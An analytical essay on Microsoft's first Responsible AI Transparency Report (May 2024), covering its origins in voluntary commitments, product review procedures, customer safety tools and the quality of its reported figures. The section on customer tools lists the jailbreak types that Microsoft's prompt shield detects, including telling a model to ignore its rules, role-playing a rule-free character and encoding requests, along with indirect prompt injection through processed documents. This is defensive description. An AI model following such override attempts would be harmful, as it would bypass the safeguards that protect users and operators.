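# Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report (May 2024)

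## What Microsoft promised in July 2023 and what it published in May 2024

The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) is Microsoft's first annual public account of how it governs, tests and releases products that use AI. It came out on 1 May 2024, according to JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and runs to about 40 pages. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, signed the foreword. The report mostly covers events from 2023, though some counts go back to 2019 and several tools came out in February and March 2024.

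The report has four parts. The first covers how Microsoft's teams build applications, the second how the company decides whether to release them, and the third how it helps customers who build their own applications on its platforms. The fourth covers staff numbers, training, research grants, industry bodies and work with developing countries. The report ends with a short look ahead and more than a hundred endnotes, most of which link to Microsoft's own pages.

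Nearly all of the report concerns generative AI, meaning models and applications that produce original content such as text, images or sound. It mentions older kinds of AI, such as face recognition, only in passing.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from computer security, where testers imitate attackers. Microsoft now also uses it to look for problems that ordinary users might run into, such as stereotyped output. In external red teaming, people outside the company do the testing.

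The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. NIST released it about six months before the July 2023 promises, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. The framework divides work on AI risk into four functions, which are govern (assign roles and set rules), map (identify and rank risks), measure (test how common those risks are and whether the remedies work) and manage (reduce the risks). Microsoft arranged the first part of its report around these four functions.

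### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had made a set of voluntary commitments on AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, IBM and Nvidia among them, joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies agreed to:

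1. red-team their models, internally and externally, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. give users a way to tell when sound or images are AI-generated;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
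7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

Under the sixth commitment, a company publishes a report each time it releases a significant new model. The White House specified that each report cover the company's safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It did not ask for a yearly report on the company as a whole, although people confuse this commitment with Microsoft's annual report.

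The commitment also did not cover GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft was already using in its Bing chatbot. Where the eight commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, and the White House gave GPT-4 as an example of what a new model would have to surpass.

The companies also did not agree to any penalty for breaking the commitments. Some of the commitments call for third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they don't specify who will audit the companies or hold them to account. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may offer an indirect means of enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the commission has in the past treated a company's failure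 to keep certain public promises as a violation.

### Microsoft's own fourteen

Microsoft endorsed all eight. On the same day, Smith announced in Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) that the company was also "independently committing to several others". Microsoft (2023) gave the details in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, a 13-page document dated 19 July 2023 that sets out fourteen numbered commitments.

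Some of the fourteen commitments restate the White House list in Microsoft's terms: red teaming (number 1), marking AI-generated images (number 3), and documenting what systems can and cannot do (number 10). Others go further than the list. Microsoft promised to implement the NIST framework across the company and attest to this in its customer contracts (number 4). It also promised to support a licensing regime for the most capable models (number 8) and a national registry of high-risk AI systems that would be open to the public (number 14).

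Number 13 is the annual report, whose stated purpose is to inform the public about Microsoft's "policies, systems, progress, and performance in managing AI responsibly and safely". Microsoft says the report will cover how its governance systems function and develop, and will include case studies. It argues that transparency reports have proved effective at making companies accountable, and that the public could follow progress across the industry if other AI developers adopted them.

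The specifics are much narrower than the stated purpose. The purpose includes performance, but a company can describe its governance systems and a few case studies of its choosing without publishing any figures on how its products behaved. A line among the cybersecurity commitments under number 6 adds that the report will include security measures and information "as appropriate". Microsoft does not say who decides what is appropriate, but presumably it makes that decision itself. The published report has about a page on security, covering threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), encryption of model weights and access controls.

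Microsoft kept its promise under the narrower wording. The report covers governance at length and includes case studies of several products, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the image generator Designer. It appeared within ten months of the promise. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) introduced a second edition, and the *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Microsoft, 2026) followed on 1 September 2026.

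The first edition is less useful as a check on the other thirteen commitments, because Microsoft did not go through them one by one. In July 2023, for example, Microsoft named two products whose AI-generated images it would mark, Designer and Bing Image Creator, and expected to finish the engineering by the end of the year. In the report, Microsoft states that by the end of 2023 it was attaching origin data to images from Designer, Paint and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model on Azure, its cloud platform, but it does not list Bing Image Creator. This may well be an oversight, since Microsoft (2023), in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, had already stated that Bing Image Creator disclosed its images as AI-generated. A table with a line for each commitment would have made this clear. The report has no update on the licensing regime or the national registry.

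### Where the promise came from

Microsoft's promise of an annual report was separate from its White House commitments, but some press accounts ran the two lists together. In the foreword, Smith and Crampton call the promise a step that "reached beyond" those commitments, and the text of the commitments supports them. Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, wrote in Quartz that the report was part of Microsoft's commitments after it signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Tech Edition's *Microsoft highlights achievements in responsible AI in its first transparency report* more explicitly called it "a promise made in a voluntary agreement with the White House". Appel (2024), in Compliance Week, made the distinction correctly.

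The mistake is easy to make. Under the first White House commitment, companies agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their "transparency reports", by which the White House appears to mean the reports on individual models. Microsoft then used the same term in the title of its Responsible AI Transparency Report, which is a different kind of document.

Microsoft has also been imprecise in labelling its commitments. The May 2024 report's discussion of external red teaming refers to "our White House Voluntary Commitments", but the endnote leads to Microsoft's own list of fourteen. External red teaming is on both lists, so only the label is wrong. Microsoft was more careful in its update for the UK summit, which used a separate colour for the commitments it had made independently.

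The White House provided a short list of what reports on individual models should contain, which gives outsiders something to check them against, and researchers later scored companies on the White House commitments. But no outside body had specified the topics, figures or period that Microsoft's annual report must cover, or asked for an independent check. When Smith and Crampton reposted the foreword on the company's blog as *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, they added that Microsoft has "an obligation to share our responsible AI practices with the public". The sentiment is creditable, but Microsoft wrote the promise, decided what would count as keeping it, and then wrote the report.

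Microsoft chose to go beyond the White House list, and none of this is a reason to think worse of it for doing so. The law firm's point about the Federal Trade Commission also seems to apply to Microsoft's own commitments, since they were just as public. But commitment 13 is worded so loosely that it is hard to see how Microsoft could break it except by publishing nothing.

### Three documents that are easy to confuse

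Microsoft and its partner OpenAI publish several kinds of transparency documents, but only one kind covers Microsoft as a whole.

| Document | What it covers | Main readers | Who promised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on one model, which OpenAI calls a system card | The tests, limitations and risks of a single AI model | Developers and the public | All the companies, in White House commitment 6; Microsoft, in its number 10 |
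| Transparency Note | What one Microsoft AI service can do, where it fails and what it is meant for | Customers who build on that service | Microsoft, in its numbers 10 and 13 |
| Annual transparency report | How Microsoft manages AI across the company | The public | Microsoft, in its number 13 |

Customers use the Azure OpenAI Service to build applications on OpenAI's models. OpenAI writes the system card for GPT-4, and Microsoft writes a Transparency Note for the service. Microsoft explained in its update for the UK summit that the note builds on OpenAI's system card. The annual report mentions the service as one example among many.

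Microsoft chose this division of labour deliberately. Under number 10, it promised to rely on OpenAI's system cards for the OpenAI models it offers through Azure, and to write similar documents for the foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) that it trains itself. A good part of what Microsoft sold in 2023 ran on OpenAI's models, so the absence of GPT-4's test results from Microsoft's annual report is to be expected and is not a failing.

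### Policies, systems, progress and performance

The four nouns in commitment 13 come closest to specifying what the report should contain. Microsoft did not define them in its commitments, so readers have only their ordinary meanings to go on. Each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Policies are the rules a company sets for itself, such as which uses of AI need special approval. They are the easiest to give evidence for, because the text is enough if it has a date and some indication of who must follow it. Microsoft's central policy is its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for building AI products in line with its stated principles. The company has put a version of it online.

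Systems are the people, committees and procedures that put those rules into practice, including product reviews before release. An organisation chart shows that a system exists on paper, but to tell whether it works, a reader would want to know how many products went through review, how many the reviewers sent back for changes, and whether they ever stopped one.

Showing progress requires at least two measurements of the same thing at different dates, and preferably a target the company announced beforehand. A first report is at some disadvantage because it has no earlier edition to compare with. But Microsoft had been running its responsible AI programme for years by 2024 and could have included figures from before 2023 wherever it had kept them.

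Performance is how the products behaved. Reporting it requires an outcome measure, such as the percentage of a chatbot's answers that contained an invented fact or of an image generator's outputs that were harmful. The percentage is not much use without the number of tests, how the testers chose them, who judged the results and which version of the product they examined. Ideally, someone outside the company could repeat the test.

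Activity counts, such as the number of staff, tools or trainings, are much easier to collect. They are reasonable evidence about systems and progress in building them, but poor evidence of performance. A company could double its responsible AI staff in a year when its chatbot got worse.

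## How the report says Microsoft reviews and releases AI products

The report covers Microsoft's systems more fully than its policies, progress or performance. In 2023 Microsoft used its Responsible AI Standard to write requirements for generative AI that follow the four NIST functions. Microsoft calls this process an iterative cycle because teams repeat the steps as a product changes.

None of the case studies covers every step in detail, so this section uses an example Microsoft mentions, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their workplace benefits.

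### From idea to release

The team behind such a chatbot would begin with an impact assessment, a document that sets out what the product is for, whom it could harm and how the team plans to prevent that. The second version of the Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), requires the team to write the assessment while it is still defining the product and to get reviewers' approval before development starts. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

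The chatbot also needs privacy and security reviews. All Microsoft products fall under the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's general rules for writing secure software. Microsoft had recently added steps from the Standard to these rules. If the chatbot runs on an existing model, the team must review the available information about the model's capabilities and limitations.

Red teams test both models and applications. At the model level, they look for ways to misuse the model and for the limits of its abilities. At the application level, they attack the whole product, including its safeguards, to find failures the safeguards don't stop. For example, they might ask the benefits chatbot about a colleague's job performance, which it has no information about, to see whether it makes something up. Microsoft said in its update for the UK summit that testers need several attempts because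 a prompt that does no harm once may cause a failure the next time.

For high-risk applications, the red team must be independent of the product team. In July 2023 Microsoft promised to share summaries of this testing with "key stakeholders as appropriate". The annual report contains no such summaries, though Microsoft may have shared some privately.

Red teaming shows that a failure can happen, and measurement estimates how often it does. Microsoft lists metrics for the relevance of answers, for hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content, and for how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) succeed. Another metric, groundedness, measures how far the source material supports an answer. Microsoft noted in the UK update that a true answer is still ungrounded if the source text doesn't support it. To run such tests in bulk, Microsoft's researchers built a framework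 in which one language model simulates the user and another grades the product's answers against a scheme that experts wrote.

The team then tries to reduce the risks it has found. At the platform level, it can choose a different model and rely on filters that block harmful prompts and outputs. At the application level, it can write a system message, a set of standing instructions that tells the model which questions the benefits chatbot should answer. It can also restrict the chatbot to the right documents, block its access to private data, and design the interface so that users know they are reading AI output and can check the sources.

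Senior experts review the tests and safeguards before launch and may add requirements. Microsoft then releases the product to a limited number of users and widens access in phases, while the team monitors performance and collects feedback. The Microsoft Standard also requires a rollback plan, including an estimate of how long it would take to withdraw the system everywhere.

Microsoft says that phased releases mean it "can be confident" that an application behaves as intended before a wider audience gets it. Phased release is a sensible precaution, but this claim seems too strong, because a failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not turn up in a small preview.

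### The Sensitive Uses program

Some products get an additional review. Microsoft set up its Sensitive Uses program in 2017, and Microsoft requires employees to report an AI use to it if the foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- risk significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

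Questions in the impact assessment help teams spot these cases, and the Standard requires them to check again every year. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission on the OECD's website also describes a separate category of restricted uses, on which the company's Office of Responsible AI places specific limits.

The Sensitive Uses team takes the cases with the greatest potential impact to a Sensitive Uses Panel. Specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security advise both the team and the panel. The team then sends guidance and a list of required safeguards to the product group. The worry about the benefits chatbot arose because reviewers doing this work had seen chatbots give realistic but wrong answers to questions outside their source material.

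The program has received over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. If the total stops at the end of 2023, that year's caseload was roughly double the earlier average of about 150 a year. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases, or about 200, concerned generative AI. DIGIT reported that the share was 77 percent in 2024. By then the program had a broader remit, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls it the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program.

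These figures count submissions, which don't always lead to a full review. The team first decides whether each case meets the criteria, and Microsoft does not say how many of the 900 did.

The report illustrates the process with Copilot for Security, an AI tool that helps security analysts investigate attacks and decide how to respond. The product team noticed during its impact assessment that the tool might qualify as a sensitive use. Early in development, the team submitted it to the Sensitive Uses team, which confirmed that it did. Together the two teams identified the main risks, including the risk that analysts could come across harmful content at work.

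Security analysts may need to look at offensive messages or malicious code, because these can be evidence of an attack. The product team therefore designed the tool to show this material when an analyst asks for it, instead of filtering it out as usual. The team also changed the on-screen wording to discourage users from relying too heavily on the AI's output, and refined its groundedness metrics. As the release widened, the team dealt with new problems every week.

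This example shows why reviewers need to know how people will use a product, since a filter that protects consumers could have made this one useless. It is weaker evidence that the review worked, because Microsoft gives no before-and-after measurements to support its conclusion that the process made the product "more secure, transparent, and trustworthy". Microsoft also doesn't say which of the three criteria the product met, or which changes the reviewers insisted on and which the product team would have made anyway.

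### Who answers to whom

The board of directors sits at the top, and its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees Microsoft's responsible AI policies. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, heads management. Below him, the Responsible AI Council brings together business leaders and representatives from research, policy and engineering. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead the council jointly.

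The Office of Responsible AI does much of the day-to-day work, including writing policy, defining who is responsible for what, and leading the Sensitive Uses reviews. Responsible AI Champions in the engineering and field teams advise colleagues on how to apply the Standard. Senior leaders choose the Champions from their own organisations.

The advantage of this arrangement is that Champions know the product and can raise problems early, as happened with Copilot for Security. The drawback is that they work for the leaders whose products they advise on. The Office of Responsible AI is better placed to be independent, so its powers matter, but Microsoft describes them only in general terms.

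### What customers get

Many organisations build their own applications on Azure, and Microsoft cannot review each of these as it reviews its own. It offers them tools, documents and contract terms instead. (The report's totals for tools and documents are a matter for the next section.)

Azure AI Content Safety is a set of filters that detect hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content and score its severity. Customers can set the severity at which the filters act. Microsoft also builds content filtering into the Azure OpenAI Service by default.

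Prompt shield, which Microsoft first released in October 2023, detects attempts to override a model's instructions. Microsoft lists four types of attack that the tool recognises: telling the model to ignore its rules, inserting a made-up conversation to confuse it, asking it to play a character who has no rules, and disguising the request in a cipher or other encoding. In March 2024 Microsoft extended the tool to indirect attacks, in which the harmful instructions are in material that the application processes, such as a document, rather than in the user's prompt.

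PyRIT, an open-source tool Microsoft released in February 2024, helps customers and others do their own red teaming. A tester supplies some opening prompts, and the tool generates more, adapts them to the application's replies and scores the results automatically.

To use the Azure OpenAI Service, customers must register under Microsoft's Limited Access policy and attest that they will use the service for approved purposes. Only customers with approved uses may customise the content filters and abuse monitoring, and those who work directly with Microsoft's account teams get the widest choice of settings. Microsoft doesn't explain in the report how it checks these attestations.

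Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes for its platform services. Under the Microsoft Standard, these should include evidence of accuracy and performance and tell customers about demographic groups for whom the service may work less well. A reader looking for a particular service's error rates is therefore more likely to find them in its Transparency Note than in the annual report. For products that are not platforms, such as the Copilots, Microsoft publishes lists of frequently asked questions instead.

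Under the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft will defend commercial customers if a third party sues them for copyright infringement over Microsoft's Copilots, the Azure OpenAI Service or their outputs, and will pay any resulting settlement or judgment. Customers lose this protection if they try to generate infringing material or do not use the required filters and other safeguards. This condition may do more than any guidance document to keep the filters on, since customers who turn them off could face a large legal bill.

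### Content Credentials

Microsoft attaches Content Credentials to AI-generated images to record their origin. Each credential is a record stored in the image file that shows when the image was created and which organisation vouches for the record. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that Microsoft co-founded in 2021.

The system depends on cryptographic signatures. A certification authority vets an organisation and issues it a digital certificate, which the organisation uses to sign the record. If anyone later alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Anyone can check an image by uploading it to a public website.

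The signature makes tampering visible, but the record can still be separated from the image. An image without a Content Credential may be a photograph or an AI-generated image that has lost its credential. Keeping the record attached to text is even harder, because people can copy the text into another file without it.

Microsoft warns that "no disclosure method is foolproof" and that records of this kind will not be enough, even with watermarks. It recommends combining them with invisible watermarks and with fingerprinting, which can help people recover a lost record. This is one of the better passages in the report because Microsoft explains how its own safeguard can fail. A figure for how many labels survive when people share the images online would have made it better still.

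### Refusals, thresholds and overruling

The report describes Microsoft's procedures in enough detail that another company could copy a good part of them, but it gives much less detail about the outcomes of reviews. Microsoft does not state how many submissions its reviewers refused, how many led to changes, or how many launches the reviewers delayed.

Microsoft's reviewers sometimes reject proposed uses of AI. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page, describes a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes. The reviewers would not support using it to identify people at traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made mistakes. They allowed a trial for checking identities inside prisons, with human control and staff training. Microsoft says reviewers have also sometimes advised teams not to proceed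 with a project at all.

Custom Neural Voice, another product Microsoft reviewed, can closely imitate a real person's speech, which makes it useful for advertising and also for fraud. Microsoft (2022) wrote in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* that its reviews, including one under the Sensitive Uses program, led it to restrict who could buy the service and to define the acceptable uses.

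These cases make it hard to argue that the reviews are only for show, but we can't tell from them how typical such decisions are. A count of refusals alone wouldn't be enough, because a low number could mean that reviewers are too lenient or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Figures for refused, changed and delayed cases together would be informative, and Microsoft could publish them without naming any unreleased product. It already counts submissions, so it presumably has much of the data.

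The report also gives no threshold that would block a launch, such as a maximum rate of harmful outputs. Under the Microsoft Standard, each team sets its own "Responsible Release Criteria". The rules for a product that misses them vary by goal, and none of those described here automatically stops the launch. For human oversight, the team and its reviewers write a plan for managing the gap until they can close it. For reliability and safety, the team must reconsider the product's intended uses. For some sensitive uses, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed.

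There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for drafting emails could be disastrous in one for reading medical scans, so a single company-wide threshold would make little sense. But the people who set the criteria also want to ship the product, and outsiders can't see which criteria they chose.

It is also unclear who can overrule a reviewer. Microsoft says that when the senior experts find gaps, they and the product leaders "agree on further mitigations and next steps", but it does not explain what happens if they disagree. Under the Standard, teams escalate unresolved issues to the Office of Responsible AI. According to the Microsoft training page, the senior leadership team makes the final decision on novel, high-impact cases, though the page uses older committee names and the procedure may have changed. Executives normally make the final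 decisions in a company, but they are also responsible for its sales, so it would be useful to know how often they have gone against their reviewers' advice.

### Testing OpenAI's models

Microsoft and OpenAI divided the testing of OpenAI's models. OpenAI tested them during development. A joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021, then reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before their first release or later deployment. Microsoft then tested the models again inside each product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. This account comes from the October 2023 UK update, in which Microsoft also said that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review.

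Seven months later, Microsoft did not mention the joint board in its annual transparency report. A short box on OpenAI describes the partnership and links to OpenAI's safety policies, but does not explain which company tests for what. The omission is strange in a chapter on release decisions, especially since Microsoft had already made the information public.

The split also affects external red teaming. In the annual report, Microsoft writes that it is building the capacity for outside experts to test "highly capable models" before release. In the UK update, Microsoft specifies that it was preparing for models it might train itself. OpenAI was presumably responsible for external testing of GPT-4 and its successors. Microsoft has since set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft stated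 that its reviews had covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its family of small models.

Only a few Microsoft teams could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, the Lokmat Times reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Most product teams had to test the models without that access. Such testing can still reveal a lot about how a product behaves, but it leaves those teams dependent on what OpenAI tells them about the model.

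The joint board does not seem to have had a firm veto. In a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the board rarely slowed anything down. He cited a new version of Bing that Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites an April 2026 New Yorker report that this test exposed users to GPT-4 without their knowledge or the board's clearance, and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a separate Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding the unreleased model to Bing.

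The India test took place before Microsoft wrote its 2023 requirements for generative AI, so it is weak evidence about how well those requirements work. But the joint board already existed, and Microsoft apparently ran the test without it. Microsoft does not discuss the test in the report, or say whether a product team could still do the same.

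## What the report's figures measure

Most of the report's figures measure activity. The four that Microsoft highlights in its key takeaways are 30 tools, 33 Transparency Notes, a 16.6 percent rise in responsible AI staff, and 99 percent of employees trained. Outcome measures appear in only three places: a test of the image generator Designer, some before-and-after scores for Copilot Studio, and two studies of GitHub Copilot.

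### Tools, notes, training and staff

By May 2024, Microsoft had released 30 tools, with more than 100 features between them, to help customers build AI applications responsibly. The 30 is probably a running total, though Quartz's headline said they were all released in the past year. Microsoft gives no period for the figure, its timeline of the programme includes tools from 2020 and 2021, and its 2025 report again refers to "a total of 30". Microsoft didn't list the tools in 2024, so readers can't tell whether prompt shield, for example, counts as a tool or a feature.

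Microsoft also gives uptake figures for two open-source tools. PyRIT, the red-teaming tool, had 1,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users award stars to projects they like, and developers had copied it more than 200 times. The Responsible AI Toolbox, which helps developers find errors and unfairness in their models, had more than 4,700 downloads a month. These figures are better than the total of 30 tools because they show that people chose to get the tools, but they don't show whether anyone's application became safer.

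Microsoft has published 33 Transparency Notes since 2019. It requires a note for each of its platform services, so the useful figure would be the share of those services that have an up-to-date one. Thirty-three notes would mean full compliance if Microsoft had 33 such services, but only 55% compliance if it had 60.

By 31 December 2023, 99 percent of all Microsoft employees had completed the company's annual business ethics course, which included a module on responsible AI. The course is compulsory, so a figure near 100 percent is to be expected. Microsoft doesn't give the module's length or any test results, and a salesperson and an engineer who builds chatbots count equally towards the total.

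Microsoft reports that its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6 percent, which puts the total at about 408. "More than half" of them work on responsible AI full-time and the rest combine it with another job, so the full-time staff could be little more than 200.

Microsoft's responsible AI community includes over 140 Responsible AI Champions, employees who advise their colleagues on the rules. More than 50 became Champions during 2023, and the whole community grew by about 58 people in the second half of that year. The periods differ, but much of the growth may have come from existing employees who took on an extra role. Microsoft says it also added full-time staff for red teaming, shared infrastructure and launch checks, but doesn't say how many.

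A growth figure measured from July would also exclude any team that Microsoft cut earlier in 2023, and a net figure doesn't show how many people left.

The counts still have some value. Reviews require staff, and a company that was only pretending to care about responsible AI would be unlikely to pay 200 people to work on it full-time. But only the three examples show how Microsoft's products behaved.

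### NewsGuard's test of Designer

The Designer test is the report's best evidence about performance. NewsGuard, an organisation whose journalists rate news sources, tried to get Designer to illustrate prominent false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. The attempts produced 275 images, and Microsoft reports that 12 percent of them, or 33, contained problematic content.

Microsoft then improved the safeguards, which include prompt blocking, content filters and the system message, and tested Designer again. This time 3.6 percent of the images were problematic.

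The apparent 70 percent fall in Designer's failure rate seems to compare results from two different sets of prompts. Microsoft writes that, for the second test, it entered the NewsGuard prompts "which had previously resulted in problematic content". This suggests that it reran only the prompts that had failed the first time.

It is unclear what the 3.6 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the original 275 images, about 10 of the 33 failures remained after the fixes. It can't be a share of the 33 failed images, because one failure in 33 would be 3.0 percent and two would be 6.1 percent. Microsoft does not give the number of remaining failures, so the figure of 10 is an inference from the wording and the arithmetic.

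A more favourable reading is that Designer produced a new batch of images from the failing prompts. One problematic image in a batch of 28 would also round to 3.6 percent, and would mean that the fixes worked nearly every time. Microsoft could show which reading is correct by publishing the number of prompts and images in the second run.

On either reading, the second figure probably overstates how well the fixes to Designer work. Microsoft apparently based the fixes on the failed prompts, and it then tested them with the same prompts. A filter that blocks a particular name or phrase would pass such a test but could still miss the same request in different words.

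Results also vary by chance from one attempt to the next, so some of the failed prompts would probably have passed the second time even if Microsoft had changed nothing. By rerunning only the failures, Microsoft would have counted these improvements but missed any prompts that passed the first time and would have failed the second.

The evaluator also seems to have changed. The first result came from NewsGuard's analysis, but for the second, Microsoft writes that "we" entered the prompts and re-evaluated the images. A stronger test would have had NewsGuard judge the results of new prompts on the same subjects.

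NewsGuard was trying to make Designer fail, so 12 percent is presumably much higher than the rate in ordinary use. To Microsoft's credit, it let outsiders test a product it was selling, published an unflattering result, and wrote that there was "more work to be done". It called measuring misleading images at scale an open research question and announced a project on it with researchers at Princeton. However, NewsGuard's prompts covered only false news stories, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of harmful image. Designer also had public incidents, which the next section covers.

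### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio lets customers build their own chatbots without programming skills. Its developers were worried about ungrounded answers, so they rewrote the system message. The "in-domain pass rate", which covers questions on subjects the chatbot is supposed to handle, rose from 88.6 to 95.7 percent. The developers also added citations to the answers, and later raised the citations' accuracy from 85 to 90 percent by changing the system message and using content filters.

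The improvements are substantial if the figures are sound. The failure rate on in-domain questions dropped from 11.4 to 4.3 percent, a reduction of more than 60 percent. Citation errors fell by a third, although one citation in ten was still wrong.

Microsoft does not say how many questions were in the test, where they came from, who graded the answers or what counted as a pass. The number of questions matters because exactly these percentages could come from a test of 70 questions, with 62 passes before the change and 67 after it, or from a test of 7,000, with 6,200 passes before and 6,700 after. An improvement of five questions in the small test could easily be luck, but an improvement of 500 in the large one could not plausibly be.

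It is also unclear whether the questions were new. If the developers adjusted the system message until the chatbot did well on the same questions, its score would be too optimistic, as with Designer. Customers also connect their chatbots to their own documents, which may be messier than those Microsoft used.

The chatbots also declined fewer questions after the change, and their answer rate rose by 6 percent within a week. The higher pass rate therefore probably did not come from extra refusals, which are an easy way for a chatbot to avoid unsupported answers. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the 6 percent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, or whether the chatbots also answered more questions that they should have declined.

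### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code to programmers as they work. Before its release, the team behind it listed three main risks: that the code would look valid but be wrong, that it would not do what the programmer intended, and that the tool would not make programmers more productive. Microsoft has reason to include the last, even though it may look like a commercial worry rather than a safety one, because every AI product brings some risk, and that risk is hard to justify if the product doesn't do its job.

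Most of the published results concern the third risk. In the first study, 450 developers at the consulting firm Accenture used the code completion feature over six months. Microsoft reports that:

- 94 percent said it helped them stay focused and spend less effort on repetitive tasks;
- 90 percent spent less time searching for information;
- 90 percent said they wrote better code;
- 95 percent learned from its suggestions.

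The figures about developers look like survey answers. They are good evidence that the developers liked the tool, but people can misjudge their own productivity. Someone who feels that they write better code may just be writing more of it. The report includes no figures for a comparison group without the tool, and no measure of how much working software the developers finished.

The second study, of GitHub Copilot Chat, had a better design. It randomly assigned 36 programmers with five to ten years' experience to write code with or without the tool. The participants also assessed whether code that others had written, with or without the tool, was readable, reusable, concise, maintainable and resilient. Random assignment lets readers attribute a difference between the groups to the tool, though with 36 people only a large difference would be convincing.

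Microsoft reports little of what this design could have shown, and none of the scores for the five qualities. It says that code reviews were "more actionable" and 15 percent faster, which is the only measurement of speed from either study. The other two results are again about feelings: 85 percent of developers were more confident in the quality of their code, and 88 percent reported staying focused. Neither percentage is a possible share of 36 people, so some presumably did not answer, but Microsoft does not say how many did.

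Microsoft concludes that GitHub Copilot is "making developers more productive". Its 2026 edition of the report still relies on early internal studies, in which developers finished certain coding tasks 55 percent faster. These studies make the conclusion plausible but don't establish it.

The report omits the results for the other two risks. Microsoft says the team tested for insecure code and harmful content, so it presumably had results, but it published neither a rate of insecure suggestions nor a comparison with code that people write unaided. A responsible AI report should give these results priority over whether a tool is pleasant to use, which programmers can judge fairly quickly for themselves. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and the people it harms often did not choose the tool.

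### The same figures in 2025 and 2026

Comparing the 2024 report with the two later editions is a simple way to test progress. The table tracks the main 2024 figures through both editions and adds two counts that started in 2025.

| Figure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who completed the ethics course | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Tools for customers | 30 | 30 | No total in the section on tools |
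| Features in those tools | Over 100 | Over 155 | No total in the section on tools |
| Transparency Notes since 2019 | 33 | 40 | No total, but 20 "application and platform cards" since January 2026 |
| Responsible AI community | Over 400 | No headcount | No headcount in the section on governance |
| Projects at company hackathons | Over 11,000, on AI in general | 738, with a focus on responsible AI | None in the section on training |
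| AI Red Team operations | Not given | 67 in 2024 | Over 100 in 2025 |
| Generative AI cases sent for review before release | Not given | Over 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026 |
| Designer: problematic images | 12%, then 3.6% | No follow-up | No follow-up in the case studies |
| Copilot Studio: in-domain pass rate | 88.6%, then 95.7% | No follow-up | A case study without test scores |
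| GitHub Copilot | Survey results, and reviews 15% faster | No follow-up | Certain tasks 55% faster, from early studies |

The training figure is the only one from 2024 that appears in the same form in all three editions, and it has no room to improve. The number of tools did not change between 2024 and 2025, but the number of features grew by about half. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft attributes 42 of the 155 features to 2024. This annual count is more informative than a running total because it shows what the company did that year.

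Microsoft has changed what some of the figures measure. The hackathon count fell from over 11,000 to 738 because Microsoft stopped counting every AI project and counted only those focused on responsible AI. This was an improvement because the new figure is much more relevant. In 2026 Microsoft describes new templates for "cards" covering applications and platform services, but does not say whether these replace the Transparency Notes, so a reader can't tell whether customers have documents for more services than before. The reporting period for both the generative AI reviews and the Sensitive Uses caseload has also moved from the calendar year to the twelve months ending in June.

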